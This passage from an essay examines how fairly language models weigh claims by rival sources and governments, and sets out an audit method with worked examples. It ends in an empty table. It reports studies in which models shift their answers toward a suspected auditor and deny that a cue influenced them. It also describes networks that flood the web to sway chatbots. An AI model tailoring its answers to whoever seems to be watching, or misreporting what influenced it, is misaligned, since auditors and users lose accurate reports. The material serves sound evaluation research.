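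The models in that study are now old, and later work has not produced a single number that separates the two causes. Bruinsma and colleagues cite the study as a reason to distrust single ideology scores, because truth, political direction, the choice of training data and post-training can all affect them at once. They measured positions issue by issue instead, which makes a slant easier to locate, but their scores still don't measure whether a text's factual claims were true.

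A fair rule can produce unequal results. In *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues (2024) examined 9,000 politically active Twitter users from the 2020 American election. Twitter later suspended many more of the conservative users than of the liberal ones, but the conservatives had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites. This held when politically balanced groups of ordinary people judged the quality of the sites, and even when only Republicans did. A rule against sharing such links could therefore have suspended more conservatives without treating anyone unfairly. The study does not prove that Twitter's rule was fair, and because it covers users from only one election, it cannot show how reliable either party's claims are today.

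The same check would work for a model. If a model believes one party's factual claims less often, researchers could ask that party's own supporters to judge the evidence for a sample of claims, without telling them who made each one. If the supporters also rejected their own party's claims more often, partisanship would be a less likely explanation for the model's doubts. Researchers should also include topics on which the evidence contradicts views held in each camp. In the United States, many conservatives resist the evidence that humans cause global warming, and some on the left resist the evidence that genetically modified food is safe. If the model still doubted only one side, that would suggest partisanship, because an accurate model should disagree with both groups.

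## Can models tell reliable sources from unreliable ones?

A model that doubts one party's claims more than another's needs to rank sources by reliability, roughly in line with their track records, and then use that ranking when it answers. Current models seem fairly good at ranking sources, at least in clear cases, but they often don't use the ranking when they write.

### Rating news outlets

Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding AI Judgment*, compared three models' ratings of news outlets with those of professionals. Their main benchmark was NewsGuard, a company that sells its analysts' reliability ratings of news sites. Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 405B each read text from the homepages of 2,302 English-language outlets and labelled each outlet reliable or unreliable, without being given a definition of either word. The models agreed with 85 to 97 per cent of NewsGuard's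 "unreliable" ratings. They agreed less often with its "reliable" ratings, and GPT-4o mini labelled a third of those outlets unreliable.

A second rating service, Media Bias/Fact Check, rated 977 of the outlets on a three-grade scale. The models matched more than 90 per cent of its high and low grades but disagreed about the outlets in between. GPT-4o mini called 75 per cent of those unreliable, Llama 66 per cent and Gemini about half. A defence ministry that is accurate about some things and misleading about others is more like these outlets than those graded high or low.

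Among outlets that NewsGuard considers reliable, all three models also wrongly rejected right-leaning ones substantially more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. If NewsGuard is itself too hard on right-leaning outlets, as American conservatives have complained, the models' error is larger than it looks. Among the words the models gave as reasons, "Trump", "Biden" and "deep state" were typical of outlets they called unreliable. The models may therefore have marked down careful conservative newspapers for covering the same subjects as careless ones, which would mean judging an outlet by its side's reputation.

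NewsGuard's analysts consider an outlet's editorial standards, its transparency and how it corrects errors. The models seem to have relied heavily on memory instead. Loru and colleagues gave two of them only each outlet's web address. Gemini's F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy on which 1 is perfect, fell just from 0.85 to 0.78, and GPT-4o mini's from 0.79 to 0.77. A remembered reputation can be accurate, but it goes out of date when an outlet changes owners, and a new site has no reputation to remember.

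The researchers then gave Gemini and GPT tools for reading pages and searching the web, told them to ignore what they already knew, and had them investigate 71 outlets. The models chose criteria much like the professionals', most often transparency. But Gemini looked at specific articles for only 21 per cent of the outlets and GPT for 33 per cent, and each searched the web for about a fifth of them. A homepage rarely shows whether an outlet's recent stories were true, so the criteria are harder to apply than to name. The researchers left a comparison with ordinary readers to later research.

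### Recognising a weak source and using it anyway

Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test* (short for Synthetic Media Literacy), examined whether models act on their assessments of sources. They invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters, so that the answers could not be in any model's training data, and had GPT-4o write documents about them in the style of different sources. The reliable documents imitated Encyclopaedia Britannica, the *New York Times* and Wikipedia. The least reliable imitated the anonymous forum 4chan, a fan fiction site and rambling, anonymous conspiracy texts. Each document carried a label naming its supposed source.

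The models faced three tasks, each with a warning to disregard untrustworthy documents:

- *Ignoring*: only a weak source answers the question, and the model should say that it does not know.
- *Resolving*: a reliable and a weak source give slightly different answers, and the model should give the reliable one's.
- *Filtering*: the model writes a factual summary from a reliable and a weak source, and should leave out what only the weak one claims.

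The table gives error rates in per cent. The ranges cover the three weakest types of source and, in the last two tasks, each pairing of these with a reliable one.

| Model | Ignoring | Resolving | Filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99–100 | 10–28 | 20–46 |
| o4-mini | 96–100 | 1–7 | 24–42 |
| o3 | 99–100 | 1–28 | 41–56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37–71 | 3–16 | 5–25 |

The 28 per cent error rate for o3 comes from one pairing, and its other error rates for resolving contradictions were 8 per cent or less. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which reason at length before answering, were therefore usually good at choosing between two sources. But when only the weak source had an answer, they repeated that answer almost every time. This is the most important failure for war news, because a ministry's statement may be the only account in the first hours after a strike.

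Every model could identify the better sources when asked about them separately. In one summary task, Gemini's reasoning contained a warning that fan fiction is not a factual source and that the document should be used with caution, but its finished summary still included a "Climate Resilience Grant Program" that appeared only in the fan fiction. Ahdritz and Kleiman observed that Gemini often produced such a warning early on and gradually stopped following it.

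Models also did worse when the two sources looked alike. The researchers paired 413 real Reuters articles with articles on the same events from sites known for fake news, and planted a trivial contradiction in each pair, such as the colour of someone's shirt. GPT-4o's error rate rose to 29 per cent, from an average of 20 per cent on the invented documents. Gemini's rose from 9 to 24 per cent, although most of its errors were answers of "I don't know", which the test counted as wrong. Press releases from the ministries of two countries at war resemble each other far more than an encyclopaedia resembles 4chan, so the easy cases in this test are weak evidence of how well models would judge them. Models released since then may do better.

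### Which kinds of source win

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, removed all differences in style by giving 13 models with publicly available weights two tables about the same invented person, building or organisation. The tables differed in one equally plausible detail, such as a date of birth. The researchers measured the probability the models gave each answer without sources, then attributed each table to an invented source and measured how far the probabilities moved. They tested 7,440 pairs of tables, each in both orders.

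Overall, the models ranked government agencies first and newspapers second, ahead of private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. All 13 favoured information with a named source over information without one, and tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers. Academic titles, age and gender had only weak effects.

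This ranking makes sense for a date of birth, since many of the invented agencies were bodies such as civil registries, which record such facts. It is a poor guide to disputes such as the Rafah killings, where it would have favoured the army over the surviving paramedic. Schuster and colleagues say that no perfect ranking holds in every context. The experiment gave models no information about any source's record or interests, so they were showing a preference for types of source rather than for sources with good records.

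A model's stated preference between sources is also an imperfect guide to its behaviour. The researchers directly asked each of the 13 models to pick the more credible of two sources, for 15 contrasts. In 139 of the 195 cases, the model's stated preference was in the same direction as its behaviour but stronger. In 38, the model stated one significant preference and acted on the opposite one. An assistant could therefore tell a user that it trusts A's and B's ministries equally and still favour one of them when their claims conflict.

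### Repetition and the word "verified"

Schuster and colleagues tested whether models distinguish a second source, which can add evidence, from a repeated statement, which adds none. They gave 13 models a government table that conflicted with information from social media users. When two users each supplied a table with the same answer, all 13 models switched to the users' answer. When the researchers listed both users above a single table, the models kept the government's answer. When one user's table appeared twice, 12 of the 13 switched again.

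Repeating one user's table moved the models' probabilities by 30 points on average, while naming a second user without repeating the table moved them by only 6. The models responded much more to repeated text than to the number of people behind it. People similarly tend to find a claim truer the second time they hear it. Telling the models to assess each source's credibility reduced the effect but mostly did not restore the original ranking. However, these models had to choose an answer immediately, and a model that can reason first might notice the duplicate.

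A source can also gain influence over a model by calling itself reliable. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) asked eight models trivia questions, then added a note that read "According to the verified source, the answer is", followed by a wrong answer. When the models had first answered correctly, Grok 4.20 switched to the wrong answer in 88 per cent of cases, two of the OLMo models in 83 per cent, GPT-OSS in 65 per cent, Gemma 4 in 63 per cent, and GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 each in 45 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost never switched (0.6 per cent). In the five models with public weights, a hedged suggestion had the least effect and the "verified" wording the most.

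Some deference to sources is rational, because a good source can correct a model's mistake. But a model that is 95 per cent sure of its answer (odds of 19 to 1) should abandon it only if the note is more than 19 times as likely to appear when the answer is wrong as when it is right. Real verification might be that informative, but the word "verified" is not, because anyone can type it. The test also doesn't check whether models accept accurate notes, so a model that ignored every source would pass it but be useless for news.

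Deferring to a source differs from agreeing with the user, which developers already train models to resist. Kumar and Chopra compared the effect of the note with that of a user who claimed to be an expert and gave the same wrong answer. The note raised Grok's rate of wrong answers by 80 percentage points, while the user's claim raised it by 1. For GPT-5.4, the note added 35 points and the user's claim slightly lowered the rate. The difference was much smaller for Qwen3.5, and OLMo-2 responded about equally to both.

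The researchers also examined the open models' activations, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent text as it reads. They averaged the activations for prompts with and without an endorsement, and treated the difference as a direction they could remove while the model ran. In three models, removing the direction for source endorsements reduced agreement with a wrong source by 64 to 78 percentage points, while removing the direction for user endorsements reduced it by at most 11. The method failed to separate the two directions in OLMo-2. The results for the other three models suggest that training a model not to flatter users may leave its deference to sources largely intact.

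### What chatbots cite in practice

Audits by companies and fact-checkers have found similar weaknesses in the chatbots people use. NewsGuard, which publishes many of these audits, has a commercial interest in the results because it sells a browser extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini.

*As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports NewsGuard's August 2026 test of chatbots on false claims that favour China. Seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk the claims 53 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for ten Western ones. The rates differed mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to discuss subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. A refusal leaves the user uninformed but does not repeat the falsehood, so the 53 per cent figure does not measure how often these chatbots treat propaganda as true.

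Some chatbots relied on state sources. NewsGuard asked chatbots in Mandarin how many Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach President Lai Ching-te. DeepSeek cited the Russian state outlet Sputnik for the false claim that more than a third of the population had signed. Microsoft's Copilot cited AmigoNews, one of a network of 13 fake news sites that the Chinese government reportedly controls. A model that discounted Chinese state media could still rely on AmigoNews, because nothing in the site's name connects it to the Chinese state.

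Live web access seems to have made it harder for models to tell reliable sources from unreliable ones. According to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, NewsGuard found that chatbots repeated false claims in response to 18 per cent of its prompts in August 2024 and 35 per cent a year later. Over the same period, the share of prompts they declined to answer fell from 31 per cent to zero as they began searching the web. Among prompts they did answer, the rate of falsehoods rose from 26 to 35 per cent. So roughly half of the overall increase came from answering more questions, assuming that the questions they once declined were no harder than the rest.

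Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, also reports that several models gave it misinformation about false claims circulating online, even after it had published corrections. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a Forum AI study that put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Ninety per cent of their answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but only about 36 per cent contained a factual error. More than half therefore failed only on bias or sourcing, where the verdict depends more on Forum AI's own standards.

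In September 2026, NewsGuard's analysts published an audit in *Politico* of how chatbots handle partisan sites styled as local news. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), seven chatbots answered election prompts involving six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites. The chatbots used these sites as sources in 48.2 per cent of their 168 answers, and told the user that a source was partisan just once. In 7.7 per cent of all answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the answer itself.

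ChatGPT cited these sites most often, in 17 of its 24 answers (70.8 per cent), and Grok least often, in 7 of 24 (29.2 per cent). With so few answers per chatbot, small differences between the others mean little. NewsGuard also built its prompts around these sites, so the 48.2 per cent figure does not apply to election questions in general. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3 per cent of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9 per cent. This difference need not reflect a political preference in the models, because the progressive networks had published much more during the period. But whatever the cause, readers would have received more material from left-leaning sites.

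### Gaining trust without earning it

A side can exploit these weaknesses by imitating a credible outlet. NewsGuard's *Just in time for the midterms* describes partisan sites disguised as local papers, which critics call "pink slime". Groups on the left and right both run such sites, and one network, Metric Media, operated about 1,200 of them. During Alaska's 2026 Senate race, American Independent Media ran the *Alaska Independent*, and the Republican-aligned group One Nation ran the *Alaska Navigator*. The *Juneau Independent*, a local outlet, had to explain that it had no connection with the *Alaska Independent*. Such names could easily mislead a model that associates local news with reliability, as two of the models rated by Loru and colleagues did.

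A side can also flood the web with its claims. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes Pravda, a Moscow-based network that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. According to NewsGuard, the network aims more to influence chatbots' answers than to persuade readers. The total does not show how many of the articles chatbots absorbed or cited, but the experiments on repetition suggest why the tactic could work.

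The clinic example shows how much a side could gain from disguised copies of its own claim. B's accusation alone justifies a belief of 0.60. If B also places it on five sites that look like independent local papers, an assistant might count each site as a new source as reliable as B. The combined likelihood ratio would then rise from 1.5 to 11.4, and belief would rise to 0.92, although the evidence has not changed. A would need only one disguised copy to raise belief in its own accusation from 0.82 to 0.95. A side with a good reputation gains more from each copy, so an assistant needs to look for copying by the side it trusts as well.

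False stories can also spread through outlets that deserve their good ratings. In June 2025, a claim circulated that China had sent a military cargo plane to Iran. Cargolux, the Luxembourg airline involved, said its tracking data confirmed that none of its flights had entered Iranian airspace. NewsGuard reports that the *Telegraph*, which it rates 75 out of 100, and News.com.au, which it rates 100, both spread the claim, and that chatbots then treated it as fact. A list of approved outlets would not have prevented this, and an assistant would have had to check what evidence the outlets had for where the plane went.

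Developers can make models less sensitive to copying. Schuster and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice, and also told it to consider credibility. When a government agency and a social media user disagreed, the effect of repetition fell from 31 points to 4. Real propaganda networks reword their articles, which makes copies harder to detect than identical tables. The training also preserves the model's existing ranking of sources, even if that ranking is mistaken.

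### How much weight a ranking can bear

Even a fairly good ranking of sources can do more harm than good if an assistant relies on it too heavily. Suppose the assistant knows that it should believe one ministry's accusations with probability 0.82 and the other's with probability 0.60, but has to judge which ministry is which. Its average squared error is 0.194 if it ranks them correctly and 0.242 if it reverses them. If it ignored the speaker and believed every accusation with probability 0.71, its error would be 0.206. Relying fully on the ranking therefore reduces error, compared with ignoring the speaker, only if the ranking is right more than three times in four.

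An assistant that is less sure which side is more reliable can still use its ranking, but with a smaller gap between how much it believes each side. If the ranking is right three times in four, the best response is to halve the gap, believing claims from the more trusted side at about 0.76 and claims from the other at about 0.65. If the ranking is right only half the time, the gap should disappear. This gives a model that doubts its own judgement a reason to treat the sides more equally, but not to lower its confidence in claims that have independent support.

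None of these studies measured how often models rank warring governments correctly on a particular type of claim. They tested models on newspapers, forums and invented agencies, and found that the models did worst when sources looked alike or had mixed records. A wrong ranking would do much more harm if a model adopted the higher-ranked side's standards. In the clinic example, choosing the wrong side would raise that policy's average error from 0.33 to 0.52.

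## How can an outsider test whether a model's scepticism is fair?

Anyone who can send a model questions can compare how much it believes each government with how often that government has turned out to be right. The test requires a list of past claims that someone has since checked, and compiling that list is most of the work. No access to the model's training or internal workings is needed.

### Choosing the claims

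The claims should all be of one type, such as a defence ministry's accusation that enemy forces hit a civilian building. The auditor picks a period, collects every such accusation by A and by B, and keeps those that later evidence settled in a way both sides could accept, such as an admission by the accused government or missile fragments that experts from both countries could examine. The auditor finishes the list before questioning the model, to avoid being tempted to drop inconvenient cases.

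A model may seem fair only because it already knows how a dispute ended. In *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models*, four models estimated probabilities for 111 questions about the war in Ukraine, taken from a prediction market, a site where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. Without news articles, three of the models put Russia's chances of capturing territory an average of 2.0 percentage points above the market price. The fourth, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was off by only 0.35 points, but its training data ran past the dates on which the questions were settled. An auditor who tested only that model could have mistaken its memory of the outcomes for good judgement.

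The auditor can avoid this by using claims that investigators settled after the model's training data ended, and by switching off web search. The auditor can also ask the model in a separate conversation what became of each incident, and discard those it knows about. But recent claims are scarce. Only three of the 65 questions about territory ended in a Russian capture, too few to score the models on outcomes alone, so the researchers compared the models with market prices instead. Those prices overestimated Russian gains by 3.5 points.

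An auditor can use invented governments so that the model can't rely on memory. The auditor tells the model that investigators confirmed 82 of one ministry's 100 accusations of this type and 60 of another's. A model that uses the records well should give the first ministry's next accusation a probability of about 0.82 and the second's about 0.60. This tests whether the model can use a record, but not whether its opinions of real governments match their records. The auditor can then give real governments the same hypothetical record to see whether their names affect the model's answers. If Kyiv and Moscow are both given a record of 60 in 100, but the model gives Kyiv's accusation a probability of 0.75 and Moscow's 0.50, the difference comes from the names.

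### Asking the question three ways

For each real claim, the auditor asks the model for the probability that the claim is true, first attributing it to the ministry that made it, then to the other side's ministry, then to no source. Swapping only the source would turn side A's accusation against side B into a confession by B, so the auditor has to swap the accuser and the accused together. Place names and weapon types would reveal the swap, so all three versions should leave them out.

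The auditor should also word each question in several ways. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) gave eight models the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that places people on left–right and authoritarian–libertarian scales. It sampled 300 combinations of test settings and found that language, instructions and answer format in particular had a significant influence on where a model appeared to stand. Amayuelas and colleagues found that differences between wordings remained just as large when they removed the randomness from the models' choice of words. Repeating one wording a hundred times therefore gives a very precise measure of how a model responds to that wording, but doesn't show how it would respond to others.

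The audit uses 200 claims a side, each in three versions and five wordings, scored with and without a justification. That makes 12,000 requests per language, which a computer can send automatically.

### Calculating the excess gap

The warranted gap is the share of A's claims that proved true minus the share of B's. The excess gap is whatever remains of the model's difference in belief after subtracting it:

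*excess gap = (average belief in A's claims − average belief in B's claims) − warranted gap*

Suppose that 82 per cent of A's claims and 60 per cent of B's proved true, and that the model gave them average probabilities of 0.85 and 0.40. The gap between the model's averages is 0.45, but the difference in accuracy justifies only 0.22, so the other 0.23 is excess. The auditor should also report the error for each side separately. The model overestimates A's claims by 0.03 and underestimates B's by 0.20, so most of the excess comes from underestimating B.

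Another set of claims would have given slightly different percentages, and the standard error measures the typical size of that variation. With 200 claims a side, it is √(0.82 × 0.18/200 + 0.60 × 0.40/200), or about 0.044. An excess gap of 0.23 is more than five standard errors from zero, so chance is very unlikely to explain it.

Smaller biases are much harder to establish. For an excess gap of 0.05 to be two standard errors from zero, the standard error must be 0.025, which takes about 620 claims per side. Even with that many claims, an audit of a model whose true excess gap was 0.05 would miss the two-standard-error threshold about half the time. Detecting the gap 80% of the time would take more than 1,200 claims per side, and few wars produce that many checked accusations of one type.

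The formula assumes that the model gives every claim from one side the same probability. In a real audit, it is better to subtract each claim's outcome (1 for true, 0 for false) from the probability the model gave it, then calculate the standard error from the spread of those differences. The standard error will be smaller if the model gives true claims higher probabilities than false ones.

The standard error will be larger if the claims are related, since accusations about one battle may all depend on the same faulty intelligence. *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* collected about 93,000 predictions but treated each of its 111 markets as a single observation when comparing models. If the 200 claims came in groups of four, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, they would carry about as much information as 105 unrelated claims, and the standard error would rise from 0.044 to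 0.061.

The versions with swapped and missing names help to locate the fault. The table gives hypothetical average beliefs for the same model.

| Source named in the question | A's claims (82% true) | B's claims (60% true) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| None | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| B | 0.52 | 0.40 |

Without names, the model already believes A's claims 0.12 more than B's, so something in the text makes A's claims more convincing. Naming A raises belief in its claims by 0.15, and naming B lowers belief in its claims by 0.18, which widens the gap to 0.45. The warranted gap is 0.22, so the names should have added only 0.10 in total.

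An excess gap of zero doesn't prove that a model is fair, because errors can cancel out. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (Satla and Nagaraj, 2026) tested whether models changed their answers when only the labels on the options changed. GPT-4o scored 39 out of 50 both before and after the change, but five right answers had become wrong and five wrong ones had become right. A model could likewise believe A's false accusations, doubt A's true ones, and still have the right average. To catch this, the auditor can group the claims by the probability the model gave them and check whether, for example, about 70 per cent of each side's claims rated near 0.70 were true.

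### Controls

Each control in the table guards against a particular mistake in reading the results.

| Control | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| A version with no source | Taking a bonus for A for a penalty on B |
| Every source paired with every text | Blaming the source for a difference between texts |
| A separate conversation for each question | Letting earlier ratings influence later ones |
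| Exact repeats of some questions | Counting ordinary variation as bias |
| Several languages | Assuming that a result in English holds everywhere |
| Scores with and without a justification | Missing a bias that only one format reveals |
| A second grader from another developer | Reporting the grader's leanings as the model's |
| Requests that resemble ordinary use | Measuring answers tailored to a suspected researcher |

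Loi's comparison of rival groups did not include a version with no source, but Satla and Nagaraj's study did. Across 40 model versions, models rated an answer 0.105 points higher on a seven-point scale when told they had written it than when told another model had. They rated an anonymous answer about 0.06 points lower than one labelled as their own and about 0.05 points higher than one labelled as another model's, so roughly half the gap was a bonus for their own label and half a penalty for the other model's.

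Exact repeats show how much a model's answers vary when nothing has changed. Relabelling the options changed 11 of GPT-4o's 50 answers, but repeating the original question changed four. A harmless edit can also provide this baseline. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026) added "according to state media" to reports of attacks and compared the effect with that of adding "it was stated that", which also lengthens the sentence but says nothing about the source. Small samples are still a problem with these controls. One of the paper's substitutions of one armed actor for another used 12 texts, so its rate of 8.3 per cent had an interval from 0.2 to 38.5 per cent.

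Scores with and without a justification can differ widely, as Chupilkin found with DeepSeek.

An auditor who tests a model's written answers, rather than its probabilities, needs a grader. Amayuelas and colleagues had three models from different developers judge whether pairs of passages, one for a position and one against it, were equally helpful. The share of pairs rated even-handed ranged from 85.9 to 97.2 per cent depending on the judge, though all three judged the same pairs. The judges agreed on which topics were worst (gender, immigration and climate change) and on which side got more help. An auditor can therefore put more trust in a finding about which side gets more help than in the percentage of pairs rated even-handed.

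The last control is for models that adjust their answers to whoever seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) put American survey questions to six models and compared their answers with those of Democrats and Republicans. With no information about the user, the models were closer to Democrats on 70 to 77 per cent of the 500 most divisive questions. The share fell to between 14 and 43 per cent when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican, and rose to between 85 and 93 per cent when the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

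The models also seemed to recognise that they were being tested. When asked to describe the likely questioner, they named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94 per cent of answers, often because of the multiple-choice format. When asked which option an unidentified questioner wanted to hear, they picked the Democratic one 75 per cent of the time. A model's description of its questioner may not reflect what drives its answers, and these were mostly questions of opinion, on which models may defer more than they would on who fired a missile. Still, an auditor should put some claims inside ordinary requests, such as help with understanding the morning's news, and have the user claim to live in A, in B or in neither. The model should give all three users the same probabilities, because the two ministries' records are the same whoever is asking.

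### Replacing names with roles and evidence

A gap in how a model treats named groups can have several causes. *Auditing Stance Asymmetry in Generative Explanations* (Han, 2026) separates them by asking about each situation in three forms. The first names the groups, the second describes each group's position instead of naming it, and the third restores the names and adds evidence for or against an explanation. Han used nine prompts for each of 32 scenarios, mostly about workplaces, for a total of 288 prompts.

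In one scenario, a model had to explain why colleagues might judge an employee to lack emotional control in a conflict at work. It blamed the colleagues' stereotypes when the employee was a woman, but the employee's own anger and raised voice when he was a man. Both answers were polite, so a test for hostile language would have missed that the model gave only the woman the benefit of the doubt.

In 12 of the 32 scenarios with GPT-5.1, and 11 with GPT-5 mini, the difference shrank when roles replaced the group names, so the version with named groups had overstated it. The result was stable in the remaining scenarios, but some of those had shown little difference to begin with, so they can't all be counted as confirmed biases. The role descriptions are also open to dispute. In one pair, the first role was described as having a higher risk of seeming threatening and the second was not, so a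 model that followed the descriptions should have explained the two cases differently.

Scoring the explanations was even harder. Three scoring methods gave average differences of 0.94, 0.66 and 0.34 between named groups in GPT-5.1's answers. When a second person reviewed 20 cases, the two readers broadly agreed on eight and disagreed on six. In the other six, the score did not reflect what mattered in the answers. Han therefore offers the method as a way to examine differences, not as an automatic measure of bias.

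The method adapts well to the clinic, partly because probabilities are easier to score than explanations. The auditor first names governments A and B, then replaces A's name with "a government whose accusations of this kind have proved true in 82 of 100 cases" and B's with the same phrase using 60. If the gap between the model's two probabilities falls from 0.45 to about 0.22, which is the difference between the two records, the model can use the records, and the names were causing the rest of the gap.

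An outsider can test whether the model has adopted A's standards, which the excess gap cannot show, by giving the model new evidence. In the clinic example, the independent satellite images should multiply the odds that either side's accusation is true by 20. The model's belief in A's accusation should rise from 0.85 to 0.99, and its belief in B's from 0.40 to 0.93. If its belief in B's accusation rises only to 0.70, it has multiplied the odds by 3.5. Distrust of B's ministry can't explain this, because the images came from someone else. The model requires more proof for accusations against A. The comparison is clearest when both accusations start near 0.5, since a belief of 0.85 has little room to rise.

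### Pushing the model in both directions

A model can also give equal answers on a first test yet respond very differently to pressure from each side. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) asked five families of models to choose between two options, then repeated the question with a short cue favouring one option, and again with the matching cue for the other. A cue might report a survey or state the user's preference. The questions covered which group of people to save from death, stereotypes about age and income, and everyday moral dilemmas.

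On average, the cues moved the models' choices by 15.0 percentage points on the life-saving questions, 17.7 on stereotypes and 12.3 on everyday dilemmas. Repeating the questions without a cue moved the choices by only 1.1 to 2.5 points. Where a model had shown no detectable preference, it was easier to push one way than the other in 44.4 per cent of the life-saving comparisons and 39.3 per cent of the stereotype comparisons. Correcting for the number of comparisons, some of which would look lopsided by chance, lowered these figures to 43.0 and 28.6 per cent. For everyday dilemmas the figure was only 8.8 per cent before correction, partly because a neutral starting point is harder to define there.

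Some cues had the opposite of their intended effect. When DeepSeek had to choose between saving five young people and six old ones, a cue in favour of the old made it choose the young more often. Such reversals made up 17.7 per cent of the significant effects on the life-saving questions and 10.5 per cent of those on stereotypes. In 78 per cent of the reversed choices that the researchers followed up, the model correctly identified the cue but denied it had made any difference. An auditor therefore can't find out whether a cue has influenced a model just by asking the model.

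For the clinic, the auditor could have one user say they are sure A fired the missile and another say they are sure B did. Neither statement is evidence, so neither should change the answer. Suppose the model initially gives each side a 0.50 probability of guilt, but raises A's to 0.52 when the user blames A and B's to 0.70 when the user blames B. A test without pressure would have found the model balanced, even though it accepts accusations against B much more readily. User pressure is a better cue here than statements from each side's allies, because the allies may have different track records that justify different responses.

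Blandfort and colleagues point out that a lopsided response isn't always a fault. The models tended to link negative traits with poor people, and were easier to push away from that stereotype than towards it. A model that accepts accurate corrections and rejects false ones would also look lopsided. An auditor who uses cues with real content therefore has to know which cues are accurate.

### Whose claims get "alleged"?

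Most users never ask for a probability, so the auditor should also have the model summarise each dispute in prose and check the wording. The check could follow the method of *Media Coverage of War Victims*, for which AlShebli, Salvador Casara and Maass (2025) examined more than 14,000 articles that the *New York Times*, the BBC, CNN and Al Jazeera English published in the first year of the Gaza war. They used a language model to help find every number of civilian victims and record whether the article named a source for the number, and whether the article cast doubt on the source ("Hamas-run health ministry") or the number ("reportedly").

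The BBC cast doubt on 951 such figures, and 98 per cent of them concerned Palestinians. CNN did so 176 times, the *New York Times* 166 and Al Jazeera 93. The researchers found no phrase in any outlet that questioned the source of an Israeli figure. The BBC named a source for 16.9 per cent of Israeli figures and did so about three times as often for Palestinian ones.

These counts show a difference in treatment, but not how much of it was unfair. AlShebli and colleagues did not set out to check the figures. Palestinian deaths continued all year, so more of the Palestinian figures were new and provisional when the articles appeared, although the researchers note that Israel also revised its toll for up to six months. Routine doubt about the Gaza ministry's totals is hard to justify because its record on total deaths is good, but there was plenty of reason to doubt its claims about who was to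 blame.

The auditor can separate a model's wording from its beliefs by comparing claims that the model gives the same probability. If it puts one of A's accusations and one of B's at 0.70, it should use the same verb for both. Writing that A "reported" a strike but B "alleged" one, or that B made the charge "without evidence", adds doubt that the model's own estimate doesn't support. The auditor should also check whether the answer mentions who controls each ministry. Phrases should be counted as a share of each side's claims, since every phrase will tend to appear more often for the side that makes more claims.

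A missing attribution can be as misleading as an added doubt. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) tested AI tools on questions about collections of documents and found that they sometimes presented an opinion as an accepted fact. In one case, a tool turned a senator's view from a hearing into an uncontested statement about the dangers of TikTok. An auditor can have a model summarise press releases from both ministries and compare how often it drops "A's ministry says" and "B's ministry says".

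The auditor should also list the proof that the model requires in each answer. It might accept A's accusation on the strength of a photograph but accept B's only with "independent confirmation". In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) list such double standards among 38 techniques a model can use to favour one side without taking a position. They gave models the same request about paired subjects, such as socialism and capitalism, and had a judge model compare the answers. GPT-5.5 listed ten kinds of harm when asked to criticise Christianity, but when asked to criticise Islam it declined to make a "blanket attack" and offered a narrower critique.

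Phan and colleagues score how similar the framing is separately from how helpful the answers are, because a model can look balanced by hedging everything. Anthropic's instructions on even-handedness had roughly this effect on Claude. Its framing became more consistent, but its answers became less helpful by about the same amount. An audit of war claims needs a similar pair of scores.

They also trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, to treat paired subjects alike, which raised its framing score from 20.9 to 61.5 per cent and its helpfulness score from 51.6 to 95.1 per cent. Developers can therefore reduce such differences, but the same training applied to the claims of two governments would remove warranted differences along with unfair ones, unless the training target took each government's record into account.

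### Who decides which claims were true?

Calculating any excess gap requires an answer key, a list of which claims proved true. If A's investigators wrote it, the audit would measure agreement with A rather than fairness. The prediction market in *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* settled its questions about territory using maps from the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, and DeepState, a Ukrainian mapping project. Both may be accurate, but a Russian critic could reject the results by arguing that neither source is neutral.

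A panel drawn from both countries could compile the key, counting a claim as settled only when members from each side agree. Neither government could then easily dismiss the key, but each side's members could veto verdicts they disliked. Suppose 120 of B's 200 accusations are true, and A's members refuse to concede half of those. The key would then contain 60 true accusations and 80 false ones, and B's record would fall from 60 per cent to 43. The warranted gap would grow to 0.39, and the excess gap would shrink from 0.23 to 0.06. An unfair model would look almost fair because A's members had refused to admit their own side's strikes.

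Another reply is to count only claims that physical evidence settles. A crater has the same dimensions whoever measures it, and no panel member can veto the measurement. However, this excludes claims about orders and intentions, and favours whichever side controls the sites and can remove evidence from them. Physical evidence may also settle only part of a claim, as the crater at al-Ahli did.

The auditor can instead publish the results under several keys. Satla and Nagaraj did this on a small scale when they corrected two answers in a set of public test questions and kept an alternative analysis that used the original answers. The table shows possible results of the audit of A and B, with the model's gap fixed at 0.45.

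| Who wrote the key | A's claims true | B's claims true | Warranted gap | Excess gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
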